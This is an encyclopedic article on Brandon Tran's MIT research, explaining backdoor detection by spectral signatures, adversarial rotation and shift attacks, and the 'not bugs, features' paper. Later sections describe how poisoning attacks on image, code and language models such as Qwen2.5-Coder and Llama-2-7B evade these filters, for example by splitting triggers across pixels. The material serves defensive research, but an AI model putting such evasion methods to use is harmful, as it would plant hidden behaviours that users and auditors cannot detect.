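# Brandon Tran: MIT research on backdoor attacks and adversarial examples

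## A mathematics student in an MIT robustness group

Brandon Vanhuy Tran is a mathematician by training who, as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how image-recognition systems fail when someone tampers with their inputs or training data. In the literature on AI security, he is cited mainly for two papers. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presented an early method for finding maliciously planted examples in a training set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which he co-authored, traced a well-known weakness of image classifiers to patterns that do predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

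### Education, papers and collaborators

Tran received his PhD from MIT's Department of Mathematics in May 2020 for his thesis, *Building and using robust representations in image classification*. His supervisor, Aleksander Mądry, is a professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS), which is presumably why Tran listed EECS as his affiliation on the 2018 paper. He also acknowledged a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation in that paper.

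His first papers were in combinatorics. *Circular Planar Electrical Networks I* (2013) came out of an undergraduate research programme at the University of Minnesota and lists his address as MIT, so he was very probably an MIT undergraduate at the time. The thesis record does not include an undergraduate degree or the year he began his doctorate.

Two years later, *A sub-exponential transition of the chromatic generalized Ramsey numbers* (Lee and Tran, 2015) answered an open question about coloured graphs. Take n points, join every pair with a line, and give each line one of r colours. Suppose that, for some fixed q, the lines of any q colours form a graph whose points can be labelled with at most 2^q − 1 labels so that no line joins two points with the same label. Lee and Tran proved that the largest possible n then grows more slowly than exponentially in r. *Combinatorica* published the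 result in 2019, according to the entry *Brandon Tran* in the mathematics database MaRDI. MaRDI also lists a paper on elliptic curves under that name, but it may be by someone else.

Tran wrote all the machine-learning papers with co-authors. Jerry Li, the second author of the 2018 paper, came from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is corrupt, and had co-written some of the results the detection method draws on. Ludwig Schmidt had worked with Mądry on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which set out the group's approach to robust training. Dimitris Tsipras, who also co-wrote that paper, was a doctoral student of Mądry's in EECS, according to his Facebook Research profile.

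Logan Engstrom came to the subject through Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which dealt with attacks on classifiers in the physical world, where changes of viewpoint and camera noise interfere with them. Andrew Ilyas co-authored that paper too, and was later the first author of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. MIT CSAIL's pages *Logan Engstrom* and *Andrew Ilyas* list them as graduate students on Mądry's project on reliable machine learning. Shibani Santurkar was the second author of the "not bugs" paper and the first author of *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), which used one robustly trained network to generate and edit images.

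Tran was also one of three equal contributors to *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019), a study of rotated and shifted images. The ML Anthology bibliography lists five publications in its entry *Tran, Brandon*. NeurIPS and ICML are the field's two largest conferences. *Distill* was an online journal, which in this case printed a discussion between critics of the "not bugs" paper and its authors.

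| Publication | Venue | Tran's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* | NeurIPS 2018 | First of three |
| *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* | ICML 2019 | Second of five, equal contribution with Engstrom and Tsipras |
| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* | NeurIPS 2019 | Fifth of six |
| *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* | NeurIPS 2019 | Third of six on Mądry's own list, fifth of six in ML Anthology |
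| *A Discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"* | *Distill* 2019 | Tenth of twelve, in alphabetical order |

### Classifiers, attacks and robust training

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in these papers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute new numbers from the previous layer's output using adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label little weight. A late layer's vector of activations for an image is the network's learned representation of that image. The final layer computes the label from this vector, so the vector must contain whatever the network uses to tell the classes apart.

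An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. If C is the classifier and x the original image, the altered image x′ must look similar to x, but C(x′) must differ from C(x). Visual similarity is hard to define because nobody has a formula for human perception, so most researchers use a distance between pixel values instead. The most common is the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this measure, x′ counts as similar to x if no pixel value has changed by more than some small ε.

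The obvious defence is to train on such altered images, and Mądry and colleagues gave this idea a precise form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x and their correct labels y. Robust training, also called adversarial training, first allows an adversary to add the worst perturbation δ from a permitted set S:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

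Here 𝒟 is the distribution of images and labels, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The inner maximum finds the permitted change to each image that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum chooses the network parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. If the resulting loss is close to zero, perturbations in S can cause errors on only a negligible share of images, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to find them. This guarantee does not extend to perturbations outside S.

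Neither problem can be solved exactly for a neural network. For the inner one, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, changes the image slightly in that direction, moves it back into the permitted set if it has left, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered image in place of the original. This method finds the nearest peak of the loss, which need not be the highest. But when the group ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They concluded that gradient search finds something close to the worst case, but acknowledged that it might miss isolated peaks that are much higher.

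Their best network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, stayed above 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a harder standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the best network's accuracy under such attacks was 46%.

Adversarial examples alter a trained network's inputs without changing the network itself. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts some of the training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Many poisoning attacks aim to lower accuracy, which the model's owner can notice by testing the model. A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning that causes a chosen error whenever a trigger, such as a small mark in the image, is present, but leaves normal behaviour intact. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so testing on them does not reveal the attack. Tran's spectral signatures are statistical traces that such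 poisoned examples leave in the learned representations of a class.

### Rotations and shifts as adversarial examples

The formula for robust training leaves open the choice of the set S. The study of rotations and shifts began, without Tran, as a challenge to the usual choice. In the workshop paper *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues took the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained to resist pixel changes, and rotated and shifted the digits. With the most damaging angle and shift for each image, accuracy fell from 98.4% to zero. The version that Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017) posted online that December has the same four authors. Tran's name appears on the much larger study that ICML published under a new title, so he joined between the end of 2017 and the 2019 conference.

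The larger study covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width or height. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. An attack is then a choice of just three numbers, an angle and two shifts, and the team compared several ways of choosing them:

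- Gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps in whatever direction raises the loss, as in the pixel attacks.
- Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, 775 in all, and looks for one that produces an error.
- "Worst of 10" draws ten settings at random and keeps the most damaging.

The table gives the percentage of test images that normally trained networks still classified correctly.

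| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Even the second row is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a network, because it involves no attacker. A photographer who holds the camera at a slight angle produces much the same effect. The "worst of 10" attack requires no knowledge of the network's parameters, only ten chances to submit an image and see the result. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts cause errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their own contribution was to measure how bad the worst case is and how hard it is to find.

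On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search achieved only about as much as a single random draw. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss as a function of the three numbers. When they plotted it for a few images from each dataset, they saw many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. A search that starts at a random point gets stuck on a minor peak. Pixel attacks on the same kind of network avoid this problem because their peaks have similar heights, so almost any of them will do. The researchers suspect that the uneven loss is such an obstacle because there are so few dimensions. Having few dimensions also makes grid search feasible, since nobody could try every combination of thousands of pixel values. The plots cover only a handful of images, so the gap between the gradient and grid rows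 of the table is firmer evidence.

One ImageNet network, defended by training on randomly rotated and shifted images, was 66.0% accurate on unaltered images and 66.1% accurate under gradient search. A tester who used only gradient search would have judged it fully robust, but grid search reduced its accuracy to 32.9%.

Rotating and shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, so the authors tested whether this loss of information explained the networks' failures. They surrounded the images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view and retrained the networks on the bordered images. Grid search still found rotations and shifts that cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

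Training networks to resist pixel changes helped slightly on CIFAR-10 and hurt on MNIST. Under grid search, the CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 6.0%, compared with 2.8% for the normal one, while the MNIST network scored 1.2%, compared with 26.0%. The 2017 workshop paper had reported that combining the two kinds of attack reduced accuracy by far more than their separate effects added together. In the larger study, the combined loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which fits the researchers' later view that resistance to one kind of change is largely independent of resistance to the other.

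They first tried the standard defence, data augmentation, which randomly rotates and shifts each training image. This raised accuracy under grid search to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised that accuracy by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten. They then went back to the min-max formula. They could not compute the inner maximum exactly, because gradient search does not find it and a full grid search at every training step would multiply the training time by a hundred or more. Instead, they approximated it by drawing ten random transformations of an image at each step and training on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower, but raised accuracy under grid search to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, without lowering accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images.

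A second measure works after training. The system makes several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each incoming image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. With a normally trained network, voting alone raised accuracy under grid search only from 2.8% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on MNIST. Combined with the modified training, it gave the best results in the study, 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network classified 75% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so well-chosen rotations and shifts still eliminated about a quarter of its correct answers.

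## Detecting backdoors in training data, 2018

In 2018, Tran and colleagues considered an attacker who tampers with the data before training begins, whereas the rotation study attacked networks trained on clean data. This attacker knows the network's architecture and training procedure and can read the training set and add images to it, but the user does the training. The attacker takes images of one class, stamps a trigger on them and adds them to the training set with the label of a target class. If the backdoor works, the trained network assigns images with the trigger to the target class. The trigger can be a single pixel. In one example, it is a grey pixel near the corner of a photograph of a plane, where it could pass for a bit of cloud.

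Tran and his coauthors claimed that all backdoor attacks known at the time left a spectral signature. To find it, they looked at the covariance of a class's learned representations, which measures how widely those representations spread in each direction.

### The algorithm

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each class, run its training images x₁, …, xₙ through the network and record their representations R(xᵢ).
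3. Subtract the class average R̂ from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Compute the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
5. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the 1.5ε images with the highest scores, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned images.
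7. Retrain the network from a new random start.

The method relies on training to amplify the trigger. In raw pixels, a one-dot trigger is tiny next to the ordinary differences between photographs of birds. But when a plane is labeled "bird", the trigger is the best evidence the network has for that label, so training should make it stand out. Tran and colleagues ran the algorithm directly on pixels, and it failed even when they switched off the data augmentation that moves the trigger around. Simpler statistics did not work well on the representations either. For example, the lengths of the clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially.

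### Why a small group shows up in the covariance

The theory comes from robust statistics, Jerry Li's field. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class, W that of the poisoned ones, and ε now the poisoned share of the class. Write Δ for the difference between the two means, and suppose that neither group has variance above σ² in any direction. Lemma 3.1 of the paper states that if

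$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some cut-off t separates the groups along v. Less than a share ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the overall mean, and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie closer.

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixture. Along any unit vector u, the whole class has variance

$$s^2(u) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\langle u, \Delta\rangle^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\,s_D^2(u) + \varepsilon\,s_W^2(u),$$

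where s_D² and s_W² are the variances of the clean and poisoned groups along u. The first term adds variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two means and nothing at right angles to it. The other terms contribute at most σ² in any direction. The direction of greatest variance, v, must therefore lie largely along Δ, and the algebra gives ⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)). Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many examples can stray far from their own group's mean. Along any direction, at most a share ε of a group lies more than σ/√ε away.

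Suppose that 10% of a class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned groups each have variance 1 in every direction, and their means are 10 apart. The variance along the backdoor direction is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 10, against 1 in every other direction, so v, the direction of greatest variance, matches the backdoor direction. The overall mean is 1 unit from the clean mean and 9 units from the poisoned one. Squaring these distances gives a score of 1 for an image at the clean mean and 81 for an image at the poisoned mean.

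The appendix proof of Lemma 3.2, which supplies the cut-off, appears to drop a factor of (1 − 2ε). Let a = |⟨v, Δ⟩| be the distance between the means along v. The clean mean lies εa from the overall mean and the poisoned mean (1−ε)a. Setting t = εa + σ/√ε keeps all but a share ε of the clean examples inside the cut-off. To fall inside it as well, a poisoned example must stray from its own mean by at least (1−ε)a − t = (1−2ε)a − σ/√ε. The published version has a in place of (1−2ε)a. With the factor restored, the argument requires (1−2ε)a ≥ 2σ/√ε, and combining this with the bound on v gives

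$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \left(\frac{4}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} + \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The bracket approaches 5 as ε approaches zero, and is just under 6 at 5% poisoning and about 7.4 at 10%. The published constant therefore holds up to about 5%, and the proof needs a larger one beyond that. This is a minor problem for the paper, which does not optimise its constants. The factor reflects a real effect, however, because as the poisoned share nears one half, the two means become equally far from the overall mean and squared distance no longer distinguishes the groups.

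The paper's measurements do not meet the lemma's condition. When the team added planes labelled as birds, the average representation of the class moved by 6.19, and the top singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613. If they added 500 planes to 5,000 birds, as in their plot of the scores, the group means were about 11 × 6.19 ≈ 68 apart, which gives a squared distance of about 4,600. The clean birds' largest variance was about 1,194²/5,000 ≈ 285, so the lemma requires a squared distance of at least 6 × 285 × 11 ≈ 18,800. Detection still worked, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments, though the lemma explains why it can work. The lemma presumably asks for more separation than these data needed because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for far worse-behaved data.

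### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues chose four pairs of attack and target classes by hand and four at random. The triggers were single pixels, X shapes or L shapes of random colour and position. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. The table gives attack success, the percentage of 1,000 test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the target class. The last column gives the same figure for a network trained on clean data, which assigns some of these images to the target class even without poisoning.

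| Target class | 5%: before removal | Poisoned images left | After retraining | 10%: before removal | Poisoned images left | After retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 89.8 | 7 | 0.0 | 94.3 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 98.6 | 0 | 8.3 | 99.1 | 0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
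| Deer | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 99.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Frog | 88.8 | 10 | 0.1 | 93.7 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bird | 97.9 | 0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

In all 16 runs, retraining brought the attack's success rate to within one percentage point of the clean network's, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter did worst in the first run, where it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to reinstall the backdoor. At 5% poisoning, the less successful the attack was, the more poisoned images the filter missed, because a trigger that the network has only partly learned leaves a weaker signal.

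The paper is inconsistent about how much poisoned data an attack needs. Its introduction says that 250 poisoned images can produce more than 90% success, but a later passage says that 5% was not enough for the hand-made plane and car examples. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed this out, but both statements remain in the final text.

The reviewers' main complaint was the limited evaluation. One asked what would happen if a clean class already contained distinct groups, such as bears, dogs and cats in a class of mammals. In the published paper, Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets". When they planted cars labelled as pets, the filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they planted pets labelled as cars, at most six poisoned images were left. An appendix reports similar results for a second network design, VGG. The reviewer was still unconvinced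 after the authors' reply, because the experiments did not cover strongly divided classes, harmless outliers or an attacker who knew about the defence. All the experiments used CIFAR-10.

### What the user must know, and what the filter throws away

The algorithm requires a value for ε, but a real user rarely knows how much of a dataset is poisoned, or whether any of it is. The user does not know the target class either, so the algorithm removes the same number of images from every class. With ε set at 500 images, it removes 750 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean, which is 14% of the clean training data. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not suffer. Removing clean images could do more harm where unusual examples matter most, as with rare diseases in medical scans, because those examples are likely to score highly and be removed.

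One way to reduce false alarms is to require two detection methods to agree. The detector in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) can report an image only if its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class and a clustering algorithm also places it in a small separate group. The clustering test can only remove images that the spectral score flagged, so it never catches poisoned images that the score alone would have missed.

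### Weak signals and attackers who adapt

An attack published in 2019 evaded spectral signatures in most of the class pairs researchers tested. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of why the method can fail. The vector v is the direction of greatest variance, which need not be the direction that separates poisoned images from clean ones. In the worked example above, suppose that the clean images also vary in their backgrounds, with variance 20 in some other direction. The backdoor direction has a variance of only 10, so the algorithm scores images by their backgrounds instead and removes the wrong ones.

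Hayase and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance of the clean majority with a method that tolerates some corrupt data, then rescaled the representations so that the clean part had roughly equal variance in every direction. In the example, this shrinks the background direction to 1 and leaves the backdoor direction near 10, where it stands out. Li co-wrote the papers behind both the robust estimator and the scoring rule. The number of examples the estimator needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class and the representations have 4,096 dimensions, so the team first compressed the representations.

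They then retested the 2018 method with single-pixel triggers on trucks labelled as deer. With 500 poisoned images, the method cut attack success from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, success stayed at 88%, and with 125 it rose from 63% to 83% because the filter had removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. SPECTRE reduced success to 0.1% or less in all three cases. The 2018 method's result at 250 images is much worse than anything in the 2018 table. That table also covers the larger X and L triggers, which may account for some of the difference.

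An attacker can also weaken the signature. Hayase and colleagues split the poisoned images into three groups, gave each group a different pixel, and used all three pixels at test time. Even with 500 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after the 2018 filter, while SPECTRE eliminated it. These results contradict the suggestion that backdoor attacks in general leave spectral signatures, at least if the signature has to be visible in the top singular vector. SPECTRE still requires an estimate of ε.

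Mądry's own group later questioned this approach in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The network became more likely to predict "cat" when an image contained a hat, yet a cat in a hat is a perfectly plausible training image. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can also make a classifier predict "tennis ball", even if nobody has tampered with the data. On this view, spectral signatures depend on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in the learned representations, and an attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples that don't separate.

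Khaddaj and colleagues instead assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the network's output most. To find it, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each experiment, whereas the 2018 method, spectral signatures, needs one extra round of training. They compared the defences on eight attacks, measuring the retrained network's accuracy on test images with the trigger. Accuracy with their method was between 83% and 85% on all eight. With spectral signatures, it was between 72% and 86% on the four attacks that kept the correct labels, but 31%, 14%, 78% and 13% on the four that used false labels. In the two worst cases, poisoned images made up about a third of the target class. At that share, the factor (1 − 2ε) is small and the scores of clean and poisoned images are close together.

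In the same comparison, SPECTRE did worse than the older method in all six settings where Khaddaj and colleagues report a result for it. Neither method is reliably better across the two studies, and the ranking seems to depend on the type and amount of poison.

### Code and language models

Researchers who work on models of source code have widely adopted spectral signatures, usually scoring examples along the top ten singular vectors instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how well the usual settings work. They used CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models that write short descriptions of code, with three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. They tried 28 settings of the defence on each of the nine combinations and judged the usual setting suboptimal in six, although in one of those six both it and the best alternative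 reduced the attack's success to zero.

Against randomly generated dead code at 5% poisoning, the usual setting left attack success at 100%, while the best setting reduced it to 4%. At 10% poisoning, even the best setting left the attack 99% successful. Le and colleagues found no setting that worked in every case. At 1% poisoning, ten or more vectors worked far better than three or fewer, but at higher rates fewer vectors were slightly better on average. A user would therefore need to know the poisoning rate to choose well, which the researchers call an impractical assumption. They also found that the share of poisoned examples removed, the usual measure of success in this literature, poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived retraining.

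The same study includes a small test on a more recent code model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. At 1% poisoning, the usual setting left attack success at 25% for triggers adapted to each piece of code and at 100% for fixed and randomly generated triggers. Using 50 vectors reduced success to 12.5% for adapted triggers and 50% for randomly generated ones, but fixed triggers still worked every time. The researchers chose the improved setting with knowledge of the attack, so a real defender should expect weaker results.

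Poisoning without a trigger is even harder to detect. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in training examples with insecure code that did the same job, leaving the written requests unchanged. In the best case, with 20% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures found a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of everything they flagged was clean. On data with no poison, they flagged one example in ten. A security scanner that looks for known bad patterns in code did better. This kind of attack is outside the 2018 paper's scope because it has no trigger for the network to amplify.

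Larger language models raise a more basic problem, because free text is not sorted into a few classes whose members can be compared. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) works around this by applying a spectral filter to the examples in a language model's prompt, using representations from a separate, off-the-shelf encoder. That encoder was never trained on the poisoned examples, so nothing in its training would have amplified the features that distinguish them.

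*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each training example separately instead of comparing it with others. It computes the example's gradient, the change that training on the example would make to the model's final layer, and measures how evenly the gradient spreads over different directions. Poisoned examples tend to produce a more even spread. On the language model Llama-2-7B, this method caught every poisoned example in 16 combinations of dataset and attack and reduced attack success to zero. It also discarded a good deal of clean data, and on one of the four datasets more than two-fifths of the flagged examples were harmless. Zhao and colleagues cite spectral signatures as a forerunner but do not test them, so the Qwen experiment is closer to a direct test of the 2018 method on a modern language model.

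All these filters need the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers the case where auditors have a language model's parameters but not its training data, because either the attacker deleted the data or the developer published only the model. With no examples to score, auditors must try to elicit the trigger from the model.

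## Adversarial examples as features of the data, 2019

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) argued that ordinary data already contain patterns an attacker can exploit, whereas a backdoor attacker has to plant a pattern in the training data.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples come from training for accuracy itself. A network trained this way uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. An attacker can reverse some of these patterns with a small perturbation, which changes real evidence about the label. Researchers had previously tended to regard adversarial examples as flukes that a better model might not have. Some blamed the thousands of dimensions of an image, which leave room for a misclassified point close to almost any correctly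 classified one. Others blamed overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its particular training set.

The paper marks Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and Engstrom as equal contributors, but not Tran or Mądry. It is therefore weaker evidence of Tran's own ideas than the 2018 paper, on which he was first author.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover problems with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if its product with y is at least ρ on average over the data:

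$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if this average is still at least γ after the attacker has applied the worst perturbation δ from the permitted set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Such a feature normally helps the classifier, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

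Suppose that each input consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers. Their means are 1 and 0.1 in class +1, and −1 and −0.1 in class −1. Their standard deviations are 1 and 0.05 in both classes. The second number is small but more reliable, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the first number's mean is only one. The sign of the first number alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and the sign of the second alone does so 98% of the time.

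The best classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. It then adds the weighted numbers and predicts "+1" if the total is positive. An average member of class +1 scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers the second number by 0.2, the score drops by 8, to −3, and accuracy falls from about 99% to 9%. Lowering the first number by 0.2 would reduce the score by only 0.2.

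After rescaling, the two features have usefulness 0.71 and 0.89, so the second is more useful. It is also non-robust, because shifts of up to 0.2 reduce its usefulness to −0.89, while the first feature's falls to 0.57.

Ilyas and colleagues proved three theorems about problems of this kind, with two Gaussian classes. In the main theorem, the extra loss an attacker can cause comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier in effect measures a change in standard deviations of the data, so a shift of 0.2 counts as four standard deviations in the second number and a fifth of one in the first. The attacker's limit is on ordinary straight-line (ℓ2) distance, which treats both numbers alike. For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions.

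A further theorem describes what robust training does here. The model still learns the true means, but in place of the true covariance Σ∗ it learns

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variances in the example rise from 1 and 0.0025 to about 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights change from 1 and 40 to 0.84 and 0.85. The 0.2 shift in the second number now lowers the average score only from 0.92 to 0.75. The price is that accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 99% to 86%. The last theorem states that robust training can bring the classifier's gradient closer to the line between the two class means, which may be why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

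### Two datasets

To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of feature. They built a "robustified" training set as follows:

1. Take a robustly trained network and record its learned representation of a training image x.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the pixels of this second image until its representation is as close as possible to that of x.
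4. Give the result the label of x, and repeat for every image in the training set.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so only the features that the robust network uses should help a new network predict that label. A new network trained normally on these images was accurate on the ordinary test set and kept a good part of its accuracy under attack. When the team used a normally trained network in step 1 instead, the classifier trained on the resulting images was also accurate but had almost no robustness. They concluded that vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the training method.

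The second dataset contains images that look mislabelled:

1. Choose a target class for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for example, every bird becomes a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
2. Find a small perturbation that makes a normally trained network assign the image to the target class.
3. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

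The table gives the percentage of ordinary test images that the new networks classified correctly. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, every training image labelled "cat" shows a bird, so a network that relied on what people see would learn to label birds as cats and get almost every test image wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

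The same idea could explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks have learned the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that reverses those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. This fits the explanation, although five designs are a small sample.

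### The *Distill* discussion

In August 2019, three months after the paper appeared online, *Distill* published six comments on it. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the overview, records that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Both rebuilt the mislabelled-image experiment from scratch and found that it worked. Tran and his five co-authors all signed the replies, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), so these give a joint position rather than Tran's own.

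In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations might carry faint traces of robust features. With random targets, a feature such as a cat's outline is initially unrelated to the new label. But if the attack makes every image with the target "cat" slightly more cat-like, a network could learn from that. To test this, Goh trained a simple classifier on only ten features that small perturbations provably cannot reverse. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it scored 23.5% when trained on the random-target data and 6.8% when trained on the fixed-target data.

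Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the paper's figure for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. He also describes his estimate as a weak lower bound. The authors replied that this concern was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target version, where robust features are correlated with the wrong class and a small perturbation cannot change that. Goh agreed that this version is more convincing, so its 43.7% is better evidence for the paper's claim than the 63.3%.

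His other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), found a gap in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that such mixtures could not have produced their results. The attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images.

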